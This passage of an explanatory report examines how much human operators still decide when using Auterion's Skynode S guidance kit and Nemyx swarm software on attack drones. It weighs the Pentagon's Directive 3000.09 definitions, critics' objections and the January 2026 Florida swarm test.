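The example leaves out several factors that favour the kit. The largest may be the demands on crews. Macaulay says an FPV strike team has three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator and a technician. At break-even, a unit without the kit spends the same on equipment per hit but flies four times as many missions, and its crew is exposed to attack throughout. The unit also needs better pilots, and Jajcay wrote that training a highly proficient one can take months.

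Repeated misses also give a target time to leave. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions, so five attempts in a row would take well over an hour. A parked gun might still be there by then, but a supply truck would be gone.

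## How much the human operator still decides

A human operator chooses the target for a drone fitted with Skynode S, and the software steers the drone into it. Auterion has described the kit this way since 2024, except in one press release that made it sound more autonomous. If jamming has cut the link to the drone, an operator who changes their mind probably can't stop the strike.

### What Auterion has said

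Meier told Breaking Defense in June 2024, in the interview that UNDEF reprinted, that his company was "not picking targets autonomously" because doing so would raise "a whole new set of ethical considerations". He said a human designates the target and "everything from there is fully automated". He compared the kit to the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile that guides itself to a target its operator has specified. "I would have serious concerns about anything more autonomous," he said, according to The Decoder, though he thought engineers could still automate much more without letting drones pick targets.

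Meier also defended selling the technology for lethal use. When he began working on autonomous drones in 2008, he was interested in disaster recovery and urban navigation. The world had since become more dangerous, he said, and a company that believed it made the best operating system for drones had "a moral obligation to not withhold our technology from defense". This is a reasonable argument for supplying terminal guidance to Ukraine, but it has no obvious limit. If it is wrong to deny a democracy a better weapon, it would also be wrong to withhold a drone that picks its own targets once such a drone works better. Meier does not seem to have explained how he would weigh the obligation against his concerns.

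When Auterion announced the Pentagon contract in July 2025, it said that its kits turn manually operated drones into "autonomous weapons systems capable of AI-driven targeting". Read literally, this is the kind of weapon Meier had said he was not making. But according to the company's user documentation, the operator marks the target and orders the strike, so Auterion probably exaggerated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) says that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A year after the announcement, an Auterion representative told Janes, more modestly, that Skynode S makes the Shrike a "precision guided and software defined weapon".

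### The Pentagon's definition

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The weapon has to do both. A drone with Skynode S can engage a target without help, but the operator selects the target first.

The directive calls such a weapon semi-autonomous, meaning it is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. Its examples include terminal guidance towards selected targets and fire-and-forget missiles, so Meier's comparison with the Javelin is sound. A weapon can use very advanced technology and still be semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that the definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets.

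An operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A type of target is too broad, because a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model would itself be selecting the target.

Meier's 2024 description therefore fits the semi-autonomous category, and the term in the 2025 release was wrong. In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons don't need that review.

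The directive does not bind Ukrainian forces. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and that Ukrainians often call any unmanned system "autonomous". The wording of the 2025 release would be normal by that standard.

The American definition may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

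### The case against letting go

Published criticism is mostly about autonomous weapons in general, and no critic appears to have made a detailed case against Skynode S by name. Some of the objections still apply to it.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts how, as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team had all indicated an approaching enemy. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He argues that software may inform such decisions but should not make them, because ground combat requires judgement about what people intend, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

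Ramos objects to weapons that attack without direct human authorisation, and Skynode S requires that authorisation. But his story shows that a person with good information can still pick the wrong target. He learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call. A drone operator who got such a call during the final approach would need a working link to act on it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of rewriting the directive in a hurry, and listed among the existing policy's protections that weapons "allow for termination". Skynode S has an abort command, but it needs a working link. The final approach can last about a minute, long enough for a civilian car to pull up beside the target or for soldiers to surrender. A Javelin is much faster, which leaves less time for anything to change. Locking on from farther away lengthens the period in which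 nobody may be able to intervene.

US policy does not require the link to the operator to last until impact. The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from the operator. A drone without a link cannot request input, so it would have to break off. The superseded version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing targets that no operator had selected if communications were lost. It did not forbid them from finishing an attack on a target an operator had already selected. The 2023 version dropped that sentence but still limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets selected by an operator.

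The software could also follow the wrong object, for instance if it loses a vehicle behind cover and settles on something similar nearby. This would not make the drone an autonomous weapon under the directive, because that category depends on what the weapon is *intended* to attack. Attacking the wrong object would count under the directive as an "unintended engagement", which testing is supposed to make acceptably rare.

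There seems to be no public record of Skynode S making this mistake, but no published error rate either. The operator may notice and abort if the video still works; otherwise, the mistake could go unrecorded. Auterion does not appear to have said publicly what the drone does when it loses both its link and its target.

A third objection is that a software update can change what the weapon does while the hardware stays the same. For example, Breaking Defense reported from the 2024 interview that Auterion was working on an upgrade that would let drones home in on radio and radar signals. Its reporter suggested that a user could load such a drone with a library of enemy signals and launch it in the general direction of a radar or jammer, which the drone would then find and destroy. Unless the operator had already picked out a particular transmitter, the drone would choose its target. Just Security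 says that the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radars in a similar way since the early 1990s, was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. It is not clear whether Auterion finished the upgrade or supplied it to Ukraine.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon that gains an autonomous mode counts as autonomous and normally needs the senior review, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic (2023) asked the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. They also called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

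The United Nations had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in July of that year that the effort had fallen short, partly because states disagree about what the term means. The 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. A treaty that used the Pentagon's definition would not cover a drone that only follows a marked target.

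### Swarming and the Florida test

Auterion launched its swarm software, Nemyx, in September 2025. It runs as an app on each drone, and compatible drones can join a swarm through a software upgrade, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion unveils Nemyx, a swarm engine enabling coordinated drone strikes across platforms*. A launch video showed a swarm attacking two tanks at once.

Descriptions of the operator's role vary. iHLS's *New Drone Swarm Software Enables Cross-Manufacturer Coordination* said that drones in a 2025 demonstration struck "without direct operator control". At a later demonstration near Munich, operators guided a swarm of eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, according to DroneXL (2025). Meier said there that software had to do most of the work "while humans make the decisions", according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion conducts first multi-manufacturer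 hybrid drone swarm strike demonstration*. These accounts are compatible if the operator picks the targets but does not fly the drones. This happened at a US Army exercise, where an operator marked four vehicles and the drones then attacked independently, according to Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*.

The best-documented test took place at Camp Blanding, Florida, in January 2026. In an announcement dated 13 January, Auterion (2026) said that one operator commanded three drones, which destroyed three targets. The operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and terminal guidance. A Pentagon official confirmed to DefenseScoop that a single operator had commanded the drones, but did not say whether or how they used AI (*U.S. military says it conducted the first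 kinetic drone swarm*, 2026). DefenseScoop dated the test to 8 January and counted four drones, with one leading the other three.

David Hambling reported in a Forbes article, reposted by BitcoinEthereumNews as *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*, that the operator clicked on each target and the drones did the rest. Meier told him that drones running Nemyx organise themselves to attack targets in order of priority, and that if one is lost, another takes over its target. The software therefore decides which drone hits which target and when, but in Florida a person had chosen all three targets, so on these accounts the swarm was still semi-autonomous.

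Meier also said that the operator can arm and disarm the whole swarm at will, but that a drone cut off from all communication will still try to hit its target, so the disarm command presumably has the same weakness as the abort command on a single drone. The Florida targets were inflatable tanks on a military range, so the test cannot show how well one person would judge several real targets at once.

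In July 2026, Auterion promised that a future update would bring swarming to the Shrikes without new hardware, but its announcement did not describe the operator's role. *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a company representative had already said in April that thousands of planned Airlogix drones for Ukraine would be able to run Nemyx. If the Shrike update works as the Florida demonstration did, Ukrainian operators will still mark every target.

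Larger swarms could make it harder to tell whether a person or the software chose the targets. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the drones are then allowed to search the area for tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. Bondar and her co-author Matt Mande want the directive to state explicitly that software directing several weapons can itself be an autonomous weapon. Nemyx as used in Florida would not meet even their definition, because it divided up targets that a person had selected.

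Auterion is also moving into interceptors, which shoot down other drones. In the first version, a soldier points the interceptor at an identified target and launches it. Meier told Biggs that this was the "crawl" phase of a crawl, walk, run plan, and that later systems could sit on roofs without constant management. Biggs does not report who would choose the targets for those systems. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the senior review when they defend staffed sites against incoming equipment.

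| What the drone does | Who selects the target | Probable category under the 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows a vehicle the operator has marked | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Shares out marked targets within a swarm | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Searches for tanks from a formation that has scattered | Disputed | Unclear |
| Hunts for any radar that matches a stored signal | Drone | Autonomous |
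| Picks incoming drones to intercept, while a soldier can stop it | Drone | Operator-supervised autonomous |

### Choosing the target or keeping control

Meier, and the Pentagon under the 2023 directive, consider a human choice of target enough, even if nobody can reverse it. Armies have long accepted this with artillery shells, which no one can call back. An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link is also out of human control and may come down anywhere with a live charge. A drone that keeps following the marked vehicle could be less dangerous to bystanders if the tracking works.

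The stricter view is that the operator must be able to call off the strike until impact, because the operator may have been wrong or the scene may have changed. CSIS describes the ability to override automatic functions as part of current Ukrainian practice, but operators lose that ability when the link is jammed. A rule requiring control until impact would therefore rule out Skynode S in the conditions it was built for, but not fibre-optic drones, whose pilots can still turn them away in the last seconds as long as the cable holds.
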